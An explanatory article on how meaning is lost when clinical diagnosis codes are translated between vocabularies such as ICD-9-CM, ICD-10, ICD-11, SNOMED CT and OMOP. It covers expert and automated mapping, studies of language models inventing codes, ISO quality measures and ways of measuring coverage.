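# Information loss when concepts are translated between the vocabularies of different systems

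## What does translating a concept between coding systems involve?

Hospitals, insurers and statistical offices record illnesses as codes. A code is a short label, such as 410.00, for one category in a published list, which is called a vocabulary or coding system. The broader term "concept scheme" covers any set of categories that a system uses to describe its subject, whether or not anyone has written them down. No single list serves every purpose, so diagnoses are often translated from one list to another, and the second may lack a distinction made in the first. *Clinical risk*, a guidance page from SNOMED International, which maintains one of the largest clinical vocabularies, warns that translating a code always risks changing or losing meaning because the two systems have different structures.

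### Why one illness has several codes

An American heart attack patient's data may be recorded in several vocabularies. According to Hripcsak, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of vocabulary mapping for conditions on phenotype cohorts*, hospital bills used ICD-9-CM before October 2015 and have used ICD-10-CM since, some problem lists use SNOMED CT, and reports of drug side effects use MedDRA, with local codes mixed in with all of these. Other countries use different vocabularies. *Real-World Use of Controlled Terminologies, Ontologies, and Vocabularies for Evidence Generation* (Ostropolets, Korsik and colleagues, 2026) lists Read codes in British records, KCD7 in Korean ones and ICD10CN in Chinese ones. Its survey of 60 collections of patient data found 89 vocabularies in use, 61 of them in fewer than a tenth of the collections. A code is also ambiguous unless its vocabulary is named.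 *Assessing the Use of German Claims Data Vocabularies for Research* notes that "C03" has five different meanings across vocabularies.

Much of this variety comes from differences in purpose. A statistical office or a payer needs every case to fall into exactly one category so that the totals add up, and a vocabulary that sorts cases this way is called a classification. A clinician wants to record what is true of the patient in as much detail as the case calls for, and a vocabulary for this is called a terminology.

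The leading classification is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), published by the World Health Organization (WHO). Its sixth revision, in 1948, was the first to cover illness as well as causes of death. According to Dublin Core, a body that sets standards for describing data, ICD-9 took effect in 1979, ICD-10 in 1993 and ICD-11 in January 2022. Countries make their own versions. ICD-10-CM, the American "clinical modification", keeps the structure of ICD-10 but adds more detailed codes, and it changes every year. ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released* lists 190 new codes, 30 deletions and four revisions from 1 October 2026. ICD-11 has more than 17,000 diagnostic categories. WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) counts 132 countries at some stage of adopting it, but adoption can take a long time. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *ICD-11* (2026) reported on 2 December that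 Germany's responsible federal institute could not say when ICD-11 would replace the national version of ICD-10, because officials must first evaluate the effects on payment, quality assurance and health reporting.

The SNOMED CT terminology differs from the older ICD revisions in structure as well as in detail. ICD-9-CM allows each term only one parent, so an infection of an organ is classified either with infections or with diseases of that organ. SNOMED CT can place it under both, so a search for either category will find patients who have it.

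Researchers have also created their own vocabularies, such as phecodes, which group ICD codes for phenome-wide association studies. These studies test a genetic variant against many diagnoses at once. Wu, Gifford and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes*, extended the scheme to these two versions of ICD-10. A later edition, phecodeX, has 3,612 groups, which its developers defined by hand in consultation with 22 clinicians. They started from the American codes, and *Next-generation phenotyping* reports that their map from the WHO's ICD-10 reaches only 2,872 of the groups. This is probably because the WHO codes are less detailed.

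The largest attempt to bring these lists together is the OMOP common data model, a standard layout for patient databases. OHDSI, a research collaborative, maintains it, and 544 data sources in 54 countries use it. The model comes with a standard vocabulary, in which OHDSI picks one "standard concept" for each meaning, usually from SNOMED CT for diagnoses, and converts everything else to it. *OHDSI Standardized Vocabularies* (Reich, Ostropolets and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Its standard concept is SNOMED CT 49436004, and the codes that convert to it include ICD-9-CM 427.31, ICD-10-CM I48.91, Read G573000 and six from MedDRA. A separate field keeps the hospital's original code.

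One reason to translate vocabularies into a shared one is that it takes fewer conversions. Translating among ten vocabularies takes ninety one-way conversions if each is converted directly into every other, but only ten if all are converted into a shared eleventh. However, a distinction missing from the shared vocabulary is lost from the converted data, even when several of the original vocabularies include it.

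### Maps, mergers and splits

A map is a table or set of rules that assigns codes in one vocabulary, the source, to codes in another, the target. SNOMED International's *Introduction* to its mapping guide notes that the same two vocabularies may need different maps for different uses. In SNOMED International's *Mapping rules*, for example, the brand-name product "Amoxil 500 mg capsule, 20" could map to *amoxicillin* or to *penicillin*. A pharmacist checking doses would need *amoxicillin*, while *penicillin* would be enough for someone counting patients on any penicillin.

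Maps between coding systems follow several patterns. In the simplest, one source code maps to one target code. In a merger, two or more source codes map to the same target code. Hripcsak and colleagues found a merger in the diabetes codes. ICD-9-CM 250.30 covers coma in type 2 (or unspecified) diabetes and 250.31 covers coma in type 1, but both map to SNOMED CT 420662003, "Coma associated with diabetes mellitus". An analyst who has only the converted data cannot separate the two groups of patients.

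Many-to-one mappings are very common, and most are harmless. Reich and colleagues count about 292,500 many-to-one mappings among the diagnoses in the OHDSI vocabularies, compared with about 54,700 one-to-one mappings. The number is high mainly because many vocabularies have their own code for the same condition, and the system exists to bring those codes together. A merger does damage when it joins codes that a coder had deliberately chosen between, as with the two comas.

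When a map is read backwards, every merger becomes a split, in which one source code could become any of several targets. "Coma associated with diabetes mellitus" does not specify the type of diabetes, so choosing between the type 1 and type 2 codes requires some other fact about the patient. SNOMED International's *Mapping* describes maps with rules that test the patient's age, sex or other illnesses, and maps that leave the choice to a person. Maps therefore have a direction, and SNOMED International warns that running one in reverse, say from a classification back to SNOMED CT, may attribute to patients clinical details that nobody recorded.

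Sometimes a code has no target at all, often because it is new. When Hripcsak and colleagues did their study, 57 ICD-10-CM codes for type 1 diabetes were so recent that OHDSI had not yet included them. Other codes do not fit because of what they express. OMOP's standard concepts must state a fact about the present, so "Old myocardial infarction" (ICD-10 I25.2) cannot be one, and OMOP instead uses a "History of" entry with the heart attack as its value. The Read code for "No indigestion" cannot be a standard concept either, because OMOP represents the absence of a condition by the absence of a record. An analyst relying on that rule cannot tell a patient who denied having indigestion from one whom nobody asked. When OHDSI cannot assign a standard concept, the database stores 0.

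### Grades of equivalence

A source code can be mapped to a target that means something different, so map makers grade each pair. The table lists SNOMED International's five grades beside the nearest terms in FHIR, the standards body HL7's widely used specification for exchanging health records. HL7's *ConceptMapRelationship* (2023) defines the FHIR terms.

| Grade | What it means | Example | Nearest FHIR term |
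|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Source and target mean the same | Atrial fibrillation, ICD-9-CM 427.31 and SNOMED CT 49436004 | equivalent |
| Broader | The target covers more than the source | "Acute myocardial infarction" to "Myocardial infarction" | source is narrower than target |
| Narrower | The target covers less than the source | An order for a medicine to one manufacturer's pack | source is broader than target |
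| Partial overlap | Each covers something that the other leaves out | ICD-9-CM 250.02 and plain "Type 2 diabetes" | related to |
| None | The target vocabulary has no match | A new code that the target does not yet cover | no direct counterpart |

Code 250.02, for uncontrolled diabetes of "type II or unspecified type", partially overlaps with "Type 2 diabetes". Both cover uncontrolled type 2 diabetes, but only 250.02 covers patients whose type nobody recorded, and only "Type 2 diabetes" covers patients whose type 2 diabetes is well controlled. FHIR has no separate grade for partial overlap. Its "related to" means only that a relationship exists and its exact nature is unknown. Map makers use "not related to" to assert that two concepts have nothing to do with each other, which is different from finding no match.

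When an exact target is missing, the usual remedy is to map to a broader concept. The OMOP documentation reproduced by Vanderbilt HIPLab instructs map makers to choose a more generic standard concept. Ostropolets and colleagues list such "uphill" mappings among the sources of information loss. One of their examples is ICD-10 Y82.8, "Other medical devices associated with adverse incidents", which OHDSI maps to a SNOMED CT concept for medical accidents during surgical and medical care, losing the reference to a device. The record then has the meaning of the target code, whatever the source code meant. WHO's *ICD-11 2026 Release* (2026) states the principle that mappings "do not redefine meaning".

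### Codes that pack several facts into one

Some codes combine several facts. ICD-10 M05.132 means rheumatoid lung disease together with rheumatoid arthritis of the left wrist. SNOMED CT has a separate concept for each condition, so the code maps to both, and the OMOP database stores two records where the hospital had one. Unlike a split, this mapping requires no choice between targets, because both are true of the patient. Little is lost if the analyst looks for patients with both concepts, but a simple count of records would be too high.

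Translating a concept can involve postcoordination, in which a coder combines several codes to express something that has no code of its own. ICD-11 relies on it heavily. Its "stem" codes can stand alone, while its "extension" codes add detail such as side, severity or anatomy. *Postcoordination of codes in ICD-11* (Mabon, Steinum and Chute, 2022) gives the example of a patient who tripped over a loose rug at home and broke the right hip. The full description takes seven codes. A stem code for the fracture has extensions for right side, transverse break and closed fracture, and a stem code for the fall has extensions for the rug and the home.

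Such combinations let a fairly short list describe a very large number of situations, but they also create more than one way to write the same thing. Mabon and colleagues show that in 2022 a coder could enter diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the eye, either with its own code or as unspecified retinopathy plus type 2 diabetes. The software had no rule to catch the second version, and a search for the proper code would miss patients entered that way. SNOMED International also cautions that when a map uses combinations as targets, the receiving system and everyone who later uses its data must be able to handle them.

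### A heart attack in two vocabularies

The ICD-9-CM code 410.00 means "Acute myocardial infarction of anterolateral wall, episode of care unspecified". The first three digits, 410, give the disease, and the fourth gives the part of the heart wall. The fifth is 1 for the initial episode of care and 2 for a subsequent one. AHA Coding Clinic's *Myocardial Infarction* (1989) instructs coders to use 0 when the source document does not have enough information to choose between them.

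OHDSI maps the code 410.00 to SNOMED CT 70211005, "Acute myocardial infarction of anterolateral wall". The mapping keeps the disease and its site but loses the episode of care. It also keeps the code's position in the hierarchy. The broader code 410 maps to the general SNOMED CT concept of acute myocardial infarction, which is an ancestor of 70211005 just as 410 is an ancestor of 410.00, so a search for all acute heart attacks can still find the patient.

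The effect of losing the final digit depends on its value. In 410.00, the final 0 means only that the episode of care was not specified, so the translation loses nothing known about the patient. One mapper could reasonably grade the pair as exact, while another who counts every element of the source code could call the target broader. Translating 410.01 to the same target would lose the fact that the code was for the initial episode of care. One Medicare quality measure for heart attack care selected its patients by the codes that end in 1, and nobody could rebuild that list from SNOMED CT 70211005 alone. Someone converting the data back into ICD-9-CM would have three candidates, 410.00, 410.01 and 410.02, and no grounds for choosing either of the last two.

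Other vocabularies divide the same event differently. The WHO's ICD-10, whose heart attack titles appear in *Changes of the acute myocardial infarction-related resident deaths in a transitioning region*, has no separate title for the anterolateral wall. It does distinguish infarctions that go through the full thickness of the wall, which the title of 410.00 does not mention. ICD-11 classifies the attack first by its electrical pattern on a heart tracing, and the coder adds the wall as an extension. The same word can also have different meanings. "Acute" covers the first eight weeks after the attack in ICD-9-CM but only the first four in ICD-10-CM, according to *A Closer Look*, a coding guide from the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Oklahoma. A patient who returns to hospital in the sixth week therefore has an acute heart attack only under ICD-9-CM.

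### Categories outside medicine

This applies outside medicine too, since goals and test criteria are also categories in somebody's vocabulary. Suppose a city council tells its police force to reduce "violent incidents", but the force files its records under legal offences. An officer must decide whether to count a threat, or a fight that nobody reported as an assault, and so creates a map between the two vocabularies, perhaps without noticing. The council may then read the figures as if they measured its own category. The same difficulty arises when a developer sets a goal for an AI model whose internal categories differ from the developer's, except that nobody has a published list of the model's categories to consult. In medicine, both lists are public and the patients are the same before and after translation, so researchers have been able to check what a map did to the data.

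## How are maps between vocabularies made, and how accurate are they?

Experts still make most of the maps that convert clinical data, by reading both code lists and choosing targets one at a time. *Mapping different versions of the international classification of diseases* (Ahmed, Nouredanesh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies that mapped one version of the ICD to another. Of these, 22 (88%) used manual methods, which in this review include running codes through a table that experts had made earlier. The other three combined manual work with software. The review understates the current use of software because its search ended in June 2024 and it left out maps between the ICD and other vocabularies such as SNOMED CT, where automatic methods are more common. However, experts still make the official maps behind most converted data.

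### Two experts and an adjudicator

SNOMED International and WHO began a map from SNOMED CT to ICD-10 in 2008, and SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT to ICD-10 Map Specification* describes how the mapping specialists work. A specialist first determines what the SNOMED CT concept means from only its full name and its defining relationships, which are links to information such as the kind of disorder and the part of the body it affects. The specialist then looks the term up in ICD-10's alphabetical index, follows any cross-references, and checks the candidate code in the main list for notes that exclude certain cases.

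The defining relationships matter because names can mislead. Eosinophils are white blood cells, so software that compares words may map "Eosinophilic peritonitis" to D72.8, "Other specified disorders of white cells". The relationships define the concept as an inflammation of the peritoneum, the lining of the abdomen, so the specialist maps it to K65.8, "Other peritonitis".

The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) used the same method for its map from SNOMED CT to ICD-10-CM. In both projects, two specialists mapped each concept separately, and the result became final only if their answers were identical. A third specialist reviewed any differences and took the hard cases to a wider discussion. *Synergism between the Mapping Projects* (Fung and Xu, 2012) gives an average of ten minutes per concept. At that rate, mapping 20,000 concepts twice would take about 6,700 hours, not counting the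 time spent resolving disagreements.

Where a reliable older map existed, both projects therefore had one specialist map the concept and added a second only if the first answer differed from the older map. This reduced the average number of mappings per concept from two to 1.3. Agreement between two specialists shows that the mapping rules are clear enough for trained people to apply consistently, but not that the rules preserve the meaning of the source, and some rules change it by design.

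### Rules that depend on the patient

Many SNOMED CT concepts have no single correct target in ICD-10, because the right code depends on something about the patient. For these, the map holds a list of rules, which software tests in order against the patient's record until one applies. For example, WHO advises coders to treat bronchitis with no further description as acute (J20.9) in a patient under 15, and to use J40, "Bronchitis, not specified as acute or chronic", for anyone older. If a doctor enters the same SNOMED CT concept for a girl of 14 and for her father, the map produces two different ICD-10 codes. The girl's code is for acute bronchitis, although nobody recorded that hers was acute.

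The code for infertility depends on the patient's sex in the same way. A woman's record gets N97.9 and a man's gets N46. If the record does not give the sex, the last rule returns no code, only a message that the available data cannot classify the case.

Some concepts need several ICD-10 codes, so the map can hold several groups of rules, each of which yields at most one code. "Arsenic-induced skin malignancy" becomes a code for skin cancer, one for the toxic effects of arsenic, and one for accidental poisoning by pesticides. The SNOMED CT concept's name mentions neither an accident nor a pesticide, but ICD-10 classifies arsenic under pesticides, and WHO's guidance is to assume an accident when the intent is unknown. Because of the same guidance, "Poisoning by salicylate" and "Accidental poisoning by salicylates" both become T39.0 plus X40, so a count of accidental aspirin poisonings from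 the converted data would include patients whose intent nobody recorded.

A map can also mark where information is missing. Most injury codes in ICD-10-CM require the episode of care, much as the heart attack codes in ICD-9-CM did, but most SNOMED CT concepts do not include it. Fung and Xu's team put a question mark in place of the missing character and added a message asking the user for the episode of care. SNOMED International expects a professional coder to review the codes that the software proposes before a hospital submits them, and does not offer its map for automatic coding.

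### The General Equivalence Mappings

Two federal agencies, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (which runs the public insurance programmes) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, published the General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs) for the American move from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM. For diagnoses, a forward file maps ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM and a backward file maps ICD-10-CM to ICD-9-CM. Each file lists the nearest targets for the codes in its source vocabulary, so a pair of codes can appear in one file but not the other.

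Each row also has five one-digit flags. The first marks a match as approximate, the second marks a source code that has no target, and the third marks a source code that needs two or more target codes together. The fourth numbers the alternative combinations, and the fifth numbers the choices within each combination.

The GEMs contain no rules for choosing between targets based on the patient. In *Managing Map Cardinality in Automatic Disease Classification Mapping*, Purja Pun, Basilakis and colleagues (2026) give the example of ICD-9-CM 065.8, for mosquito-borne hemorrhagic fever, which maps to both dengue hemorrhagic fever (A91) and chikungunya (A92.0). A patient coded 065.8 may have had either disease, and the GEMs don't indicate which. The agencies also issued a version for billing that avoids this choice by giving each code a single target.

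In their review, Ahmed and colleagues found that 17 of the 25 studies (68%) relied on the GEMs or the billing version, although the GEMs were designed more for billing than for clinical research. One of these studies, by Turer and colleagues in 2015, compared the maps with records that coders had coded in both vocabularies. The maps reproduced most of the coders' choices, but many of the one-to-one matches were only approximate. The mismatches came from differences in how coders interpreted a case and in where a code was in the hierarchy.

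### Matching by name, through the UMLS and by hierarchy

Software can find candidate matches much faster than a specialist, and the simplest way is to compare names. Jung, Yu and Yi (2026), in *Clinical Terminology Mapping Service Based on Information Retrieval*, built a search engine over the descriptions in SNOMED CT. It adds synonyms from an NLM dictionary to each query, so a search for "malignant tumor resection" also looks for "cancer" and "excision". It also matches the beginnings of words, so "rectal" finds "rectum". They tested it on 1,753 ICD-9-CM procedure codes for which the NLM had published a single SNOMED CT match, and that match was among the first ten results for 1,686 of the codes (96%).

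The figure is high partly because the test used procedures with exactly one published match, which are the simplest to convert. A person would still have to pick the right answer out of ten. MetaMap, an older NLM program for finding medical concepts in text, found the match for 64.8% of the codes, but the researchers could not score it in the same way because its output has no usable ranking.

Jung and colleagues examined 40 of the terms for which their engine had missed the official match, and judged that its own proposal might be more suitable for 16 of them. For "Pulmonary scan", the NLM's map gives "Imaging of lung", while the engine proposed "Radionuclide study of lung". They also warn that synonyms that help a search can hide a distinction. In everyday language, "excision" and "resection" mean much the same, but the American procedure classification separates them by how much tissue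 the surgeon removes.

Another way to map vocabularies is through the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), the NLM's collection of more than 200 biomedical vocabularies. Its editors give terms with the same meaning a shared concept identifier, so two codes under one identifier count as a match. Both SNOMED CT projects checked the specialists' work against older maps, including these matches.

Software can also use the hierarchy to find the broader targets that map makers choose when no exact match exists. Within the ICD family, it can often do this by dropping the last characters of a code. Fung and Xu shortened the ICD-10-CM targets of 5,264 concepts and got the correct ICD-10 target for 80% of them.

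The three hybrid studies in the 2026 review combined these methods. Software generated candidate matches from the wording of the codes or from existing tables. One study then narrowed these down with a reasoner, a program that works out logical relationships from the definitions in SNOMED CT. Two of the three left the ambiguous cases to experts.

Of the 25 studies, nine (36%) used at least two strategies to reduce information loss, such as falling back to a parent code, accepting the closest reasonable target, or using a residual category such as "other". Four relied on expert review alone, and 12 (48%) took no extra step. Twelve of the 25 either dropped the codes that had no target or did not report what happened to them.

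There is even less evidence on accuracy. Only three studies had dual-coded records, and only one used them to calculate precision and recall. In that study, 80.2% of the targets the method proposed were correct (precision), and the method proposed 70.4% of the correct targets (recall).

### How far do official maps agree?

Without dual-coded records, a map can still be judged by comparing it with one that other experts made. Fung and Xu did this indirectly in 2012. They wrote a program that took the ICD-10 target of a SNOMED CT concept and converted it to ICD-10-CM, keeping the code if it was valid in both classifications and otherwise adding the digits for "unspecified". Of the 4,317 targets generated, 3,341 (77%) matched the NLM's published map. Agreement was 88% where the code was valid in both classifications, but only 35% for four-character codes ending in .8, which are mostly residual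 categories that ICD-10-CM often splits into more specific codes.

The two researchers also reviewed 100 of the 976 disagreements. In 63, the SNOMED CT concept included a detail that ICD-10-CM could express and ICD-10 could not. Two came from structural differences between the classifications, and in six the code was the same but in a different position. Only 29 came from experts interpreting a term differently. Neither index contains "allodynia" (pain from something that does not normally hurt). The ICD-10 specialists put it under "Other and unspecified disturbances of skin sensation" and the ICD-10-CM specialists under "Hyperesthesia".

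If that sample is typical, differences of judgment affected 6% to 7% of the generated targets. The rate could be higher between fully separate teams, because these two projects shared methods, tools and data, and the ICD-10-CM team had checked its work against the part of the ICD-10 map that existed at the time.

More recently, Reynares and Splendiani compared OHDSI's and SNOMED International's maps from ICD-10 to SNOMED CT in *Quality issues on mappings between ICD10 and SNOMED CT* (April 2026). Of the 1,747 ICD-10 codes that both maps link to exactly one SNOMED CT concept, 481 (27.5%) have a different concept in each map. In 47% of these mismatches one concept was an ancestor of the other, and in 10% the two were siblings. For "Zoster encephalitis", an inflammation of the brain, OHDSI has "Herpes zoster encephalitis" and SNOMED International has "Herpes zoster myelitis", which affects the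 spinal cord. Changes between vocabulary versions explained 4% of the mismatches and plain errors 2%. The causes of the other 37% are unknown.

The 27.5% is not a rate of expert error, because the comparison reads SNOMED International's map backwards. That map was built to run from SNOMED CT to ICD-10. For example, ICD-10 B97.2 covers coronavirus as the cause of diseases classified elsewhere. OHDSI maps it to "Disease caused by Coronaviridae", while the only SNOMED CT concept that SNOMED International maps to it is "Pneumonia caused by Human coronavirus". SNOMED International's link is reasonable for coding a patient with that pneumonia, but in reverse it would assign pneumonia to every patient with B97.2. OHDSI had the broader concept in 218 of the 224 mismatches in level, as one would expect if reverse reading caused many of them.

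Reynares and Splendiani counted ten OHDSI targets as errors because they were invalid in the international SNOMED CT releases they checked. All ten have the long identifiers that SNOMED CT uses for concepts from national extensions, so some may be valid in the British or American edition. The comparison is better evidence that a data pipeline using both maps at different points will give some patients with the same ICD-10 code different SNOMED CT concepts. This is very hard to detect afterwards.

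### Asking a language model for the code

Large language models have learned a great deal of medical vocabulary, but early tests found them poor at recalling codes. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) asked two models for the identifiers of 18,988 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of the signs and symptoms of disease, and 4,023 terms for parts of the cell from the Gene Ontology. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the correct identifier for 8.8% of the Human Phenotype Ontology terms and 17.8% of the Gene Ontology terms.

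The best predictor of success was the models' exposure to the identifier. The models did better on identifiers that appeared often in published articles and on terms that researchers had often used to annotate diseases or proteins. For terms that researchers had never used for annotation, the models were right less than 0.5% of the time. The length of a term and its depth in the hierarchy made little difference.

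Extra training does not reliably teach a language model to map terms it has not seen. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 200 pairs of terms and identifiers from each of three vocabularies. It memorised many of the Gene Ontology pairs but did not improve on Gene Ontology terms outside the training set. It improved on unseen terms only when matching proteins to gene symbols, which resemble the protein names, as TP53 resembles "tumor protein p53". Most SNOMED CT and ICD identifiers do not resemble the names of their terms, so a model can interpret a diagnosis correctly and still be unable to work out its code.

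Newer models make the same kind of mistake. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which now have successors, could label phrases in hospital discharge summaries with SNOMED CT codes. Between 11% and 19% of the codes the models produced from memory did not exist in the current American edition. Among distinct codes the share was between 19% and 55%, because the models repeated many of their valid codes but produced many different invalid ones that each appeared rarely. Some of the invalid codes were retired, some came from other countries' editions, and others were made up.

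Born and colleagues found almost no link between how common a concept was in discharge summaries and how often the models invented a code for it. This does not contradict the earlier result, because a condition can be common in doctors' notes while its identifier rarely appears in the text that models learn from.

### Letting the model look codes up

Software can catch an invalid code by checking it against the official list, but a valid code for the wrong concept will pass that check. Ahn, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization*, found both kinds of error when they asked a model for the OMOP identifiers of 48 medicines without any way to look them up. It got none right. About 10% of the identifiers it gave did not exist, and the rest belonged to other concepts.

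The model was then given access to Athena, OHDSI's online vocabulary service. The system interprets the term, for example reading "CP" as chest pain, queries Athena, and chooses among the concepts returned. With this access, all 48 identifiers were valid.

In a second test, Ahn and colleagues used 150 terms for measurements, procedures and medicines that staff at a Texas health system had already mapped. Medical experts scored each mapping from 0 (completely wrong) to 2 (optimal). On the 142 terms that both had mapped, Ahn and colleagues' system averaged 1.61 and the staff 1.39. The experts judged 8.5% of the system's mappings completely wrong, compared with 24.6% of the staff's. However, only one of the two experts scored each term, and the staff's mappings came from routine work, not from two people mapping each term and resolving disagreements. The result is good evidence that a model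 with a lookup tool can beat routine local mapping, at least for short terms outside diagnosis.

Lookup was less successful in the study by Born and colleagues. They searched SNOMED CT for the five names closest to each phrase and let the model choose one. This almost eliminated invalid codes, but the best score for overlap with the reference labels was only 14.6%, compared with 50.5% for KIRI, a dictionary-based program. The task was harder than Ahn's because the models also had to find the right phrases in long notes. In addition, a model cannot choose the correct concept if the search has not returned it.

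The test also favoured the specialised programs. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells one of these programs, and they used it to relabel the test notes. They retrained KIRI on the new labels but gave the language models no examples. The counts of invalid codes do not depend on those labels, so they are more reliable than the comparison with other programs.

Developers have responded by limiting what the model decides. *MTDiag* (2026), a set of diagnostic cases, first asked Google's medical model MedGemma for UMLS identifiers but dropped this approach because the model invented them. In ordinary search, exact matching missed many terms, and fuzzy matching ranked names highly for superficial similarities.

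*Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a collection of artificial patient records, describes a pipeline that discards every SNOMED CT code the model proposes but keeps the model's name for the diagnosis. The software looks for that exact name in SNOMED CT, then tries the official map from SNOMED CT to ICD-10-CM, then looks for a nearly identical name. If all three fail, it takes the concept whose name is closest in meaning according to a language model trained on biomedical terms. The second step uses a one-way map in reverse and, when several concepts match, picks the one with the most similar name, so it can add details that nobody recorded, as with the coronavirus code.

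In *UMCR* (2026), exact matches with a known synonym settled between 64% and 87% of the phrases in four sets of medical text. A language model handled the rest by searching the vocabulary and moving between parent and child concepts, using an average of 3.6 to 6.0 tool calls per phrase. It took more steps on the links it got wrong than on those it got right, so a map maker could use the number of steps to decide which links an expert should check first.

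### Choosing how many targets to return

Most automatic methods return one target per source code, so they cannot represent a code that needs several. Returning a fixed number of targets for every code does not work well either, since most ICD codes have only one correct match. Purja Pun and colleagues addressed this by having a language model decide how many targets to keep.

Their method starts with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar meanings lie close together. For each source code, the software collects the five closest target codes, plus any target whose own closest match is that source code. It then gives Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, these candidates as a multiple-choice question, and the model can choose several, one or none. The researchers tested the method on the chapters for digestive, infectious and respiratory diseases, mapping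 in both directions between ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM and between ICD-11 and the Australian version of ICD-10. The table gives the range of scores over these 12 tests. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, and coverage is the share of source codes that received any target.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every target above a similarity threshold | 0.16–0.52 | 0.49–0.82 | 0.26–0.56 | 0.57–0.93 |
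| The five closest targets | 0.17–0.21 | 0.71–0.91 | 0.28–0.34 | 1.00 |
| Closest matches in both directions | 0.39–0.70 | 0.53–0.85 | 0.50–0.74 | 1.00 |
| Candidates, then selection by the model | 0.47–0.71 | 0.53–0.85 | 0.53–0.77 | 0.98–1.00 |

The best result was for mapping digestive diseases from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM, where 29% of the proposed targets were wrong and the method missed 15% of the correct ones. This is useful as a first draft for experts, who would have far fewer wrong candidates to reject than with the five closest targets, but it is not accurate enough to convert patient data without review.

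Giving the model more candidates lowered precision considerably and barely raised recall, because the extra candidates were close to the correct answer but wrong, such as related conditions of the same organ. The model also often chose the wrong level of detail. Between 11% and 37% of the parent codes it selected were the parent of the correct answer, and the scoring counted these as wrong.

The reference answers also have weaknesses. For the American codes, they were the GEMs, which include approximate matches. For ICD-11, the researchers chained two official maps through ICD-10, and no expert reviewed the result. They also left out codes whose targets all lie in a different chapter, which probably made the task easier.

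### What ISO 21564 asks of a good map

Scores like these measure how closely a method reproduces an existing map, but a map can score well and still be wrong for its use. The International Organization for Standardization has tried to define quality more broadly in *Health informatics — Terminology resource map quality measures and requirements (MapQual)* (ISO 21564, 2025). It lists 17 determinants of quality, which assessors score separately, with lower scores being better. The score a map needs depends on its use, and the standard discusses direct patient care separately from administration and planning.

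Several determinants concern equivalence. Assessors grade each entry 0 if the meanings are the same, 1 if the target covers all of the source's meaning, 2 if it covers only part of it, 3 if the target is only the best of many overlapping options, and 4 if no map is possible. A broader target scores better than a narrower one, so losing a detail counts as less serious than adding one that the source does not support.

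ISO summarises a whole map by its median grade, either for all entries or for the most important ones, such as common diagnoses. The median can hide missing matches, since a map with 60 exact matches and 40 codes that have no target would have a perfect median of 0. ISO therefore also considers the share of entries that fall outside an acceptable limit. In one example, for planning health services, it accepts 5% of entries at grade 2 or worse. If many entries have no possible target, it advises reconsidering the map altogether, since having no map may be safer and cheaper.

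ISO also wants the grade of every entry published with the map, so that users can see where the meaning may have changed. SNOMED International's specification for its ICD-10 map states that a grade is usually not appropriate, because the two systems represent information so differently, and that the map should lead to the code that expresses the concept in ICD-10's terms. This makes sense for coders, whose job is to follow ICD-10's rules, under which J20.9 is the correct code for a 14-year-old with bronchitis. It is less helpful to a researcher who receives only the converted codes and needs to know which ones rest on a default. The GEMs flag approximate matches, which gives that researcher some warning but does not show what changed.

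Other determinants concern how people make and maintain the map. Its documentation should state a single precise purpose, the intended use, the expected benefits and the people involved, and describe the method well enough for others to repeat it. The standard also covers validation, the process for reaching consensus, staffing and maintenance.

Its test of currency is whether the map matches the versions of both vocabularies that are in use. Official maps can use different versions even when their publishers release them within months of each other. In the comparison by Reynares and Splendiani, OHDSI's map used the 2021 release of ICD-10 and SNOMED International's used the 2016 version. An OMOP database keeps the hospital's original code beside the converted one, so its owners can apply a newer map to old records, which they couldn't do if they had kept only the converted codes.

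## How is lost information measured?

Researchers who still have the original codes can measure the loss by comparing them with the converted ones. The simplest measure is coverage. Other measures use information theory, expert judgment or counts of patients, and each can give a different result for the same map.

### Coverage by code and by record

Coverage by code is the share of distinct source codes that have a target. Coverage by record is the share of records whose code has a target. The two can differ widely. In *Transforming and evaluating the UK Biobank to the OMOP Common Data Model*, Papez, Moinat and colleagues (2022) describe converting data from a study of about 500,000 British volunteers. The volunteers' reports of their medicines used 3,737 different terms. The team mapped 1,100 of these (29%), but those terms accounted for 88% of the 1.38 million medication records.

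Coverage is usually higher when measured by record than by code, because a few common codes make up most records and mappers tend to start with them. *Transforming Primary Care Data*, a French study, mapped 7% of the names that doctors had used for laboratory tests and covered 88% of the test results. Coverage by record can also be lower. Papez and colleagues mapped 44 of the 86 codes (51%) for where a patient was admitted from in UK Biobank's hospital data. These covered only 8% of the records, so the unmapped codes included some very common ones.

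The share of codes mapped and the share of records covered do not show whether the mapped codes are the ones a study needs. The companies that supply software to British family doctors had added 20,990 codes of their own, and the UK Biobank team mapped only the 41 related to COVID-19. Those 41 made up 0.19% of the codes and 0.19% of the records, yet they captured about 60% of the COVID-19 cases the team found in primary care data. In another vocabulary, the team covered 98% of the records but had no target for a code named "Coronavirus". Gaps like this caused the converted data to miss seven of the 3,093 participants with COVID-19.

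Coverage also depends on what the researcher counts. Papez, Moinat and colleagues (2021) converted the records of heart failure patients and mapped 82% of all the codes in the Read vocabulary, but 98% of the codes that appeared in the data (*Transforming and evaluating electronic health record disease phenotyping algorithms*). Their coverage of laboratory records was only 54%, partly because the source had many empty fields. One type of entry produced about 55% of the unmapped rows, and most of its rows held a zero, which meant that nobody had entered a value.

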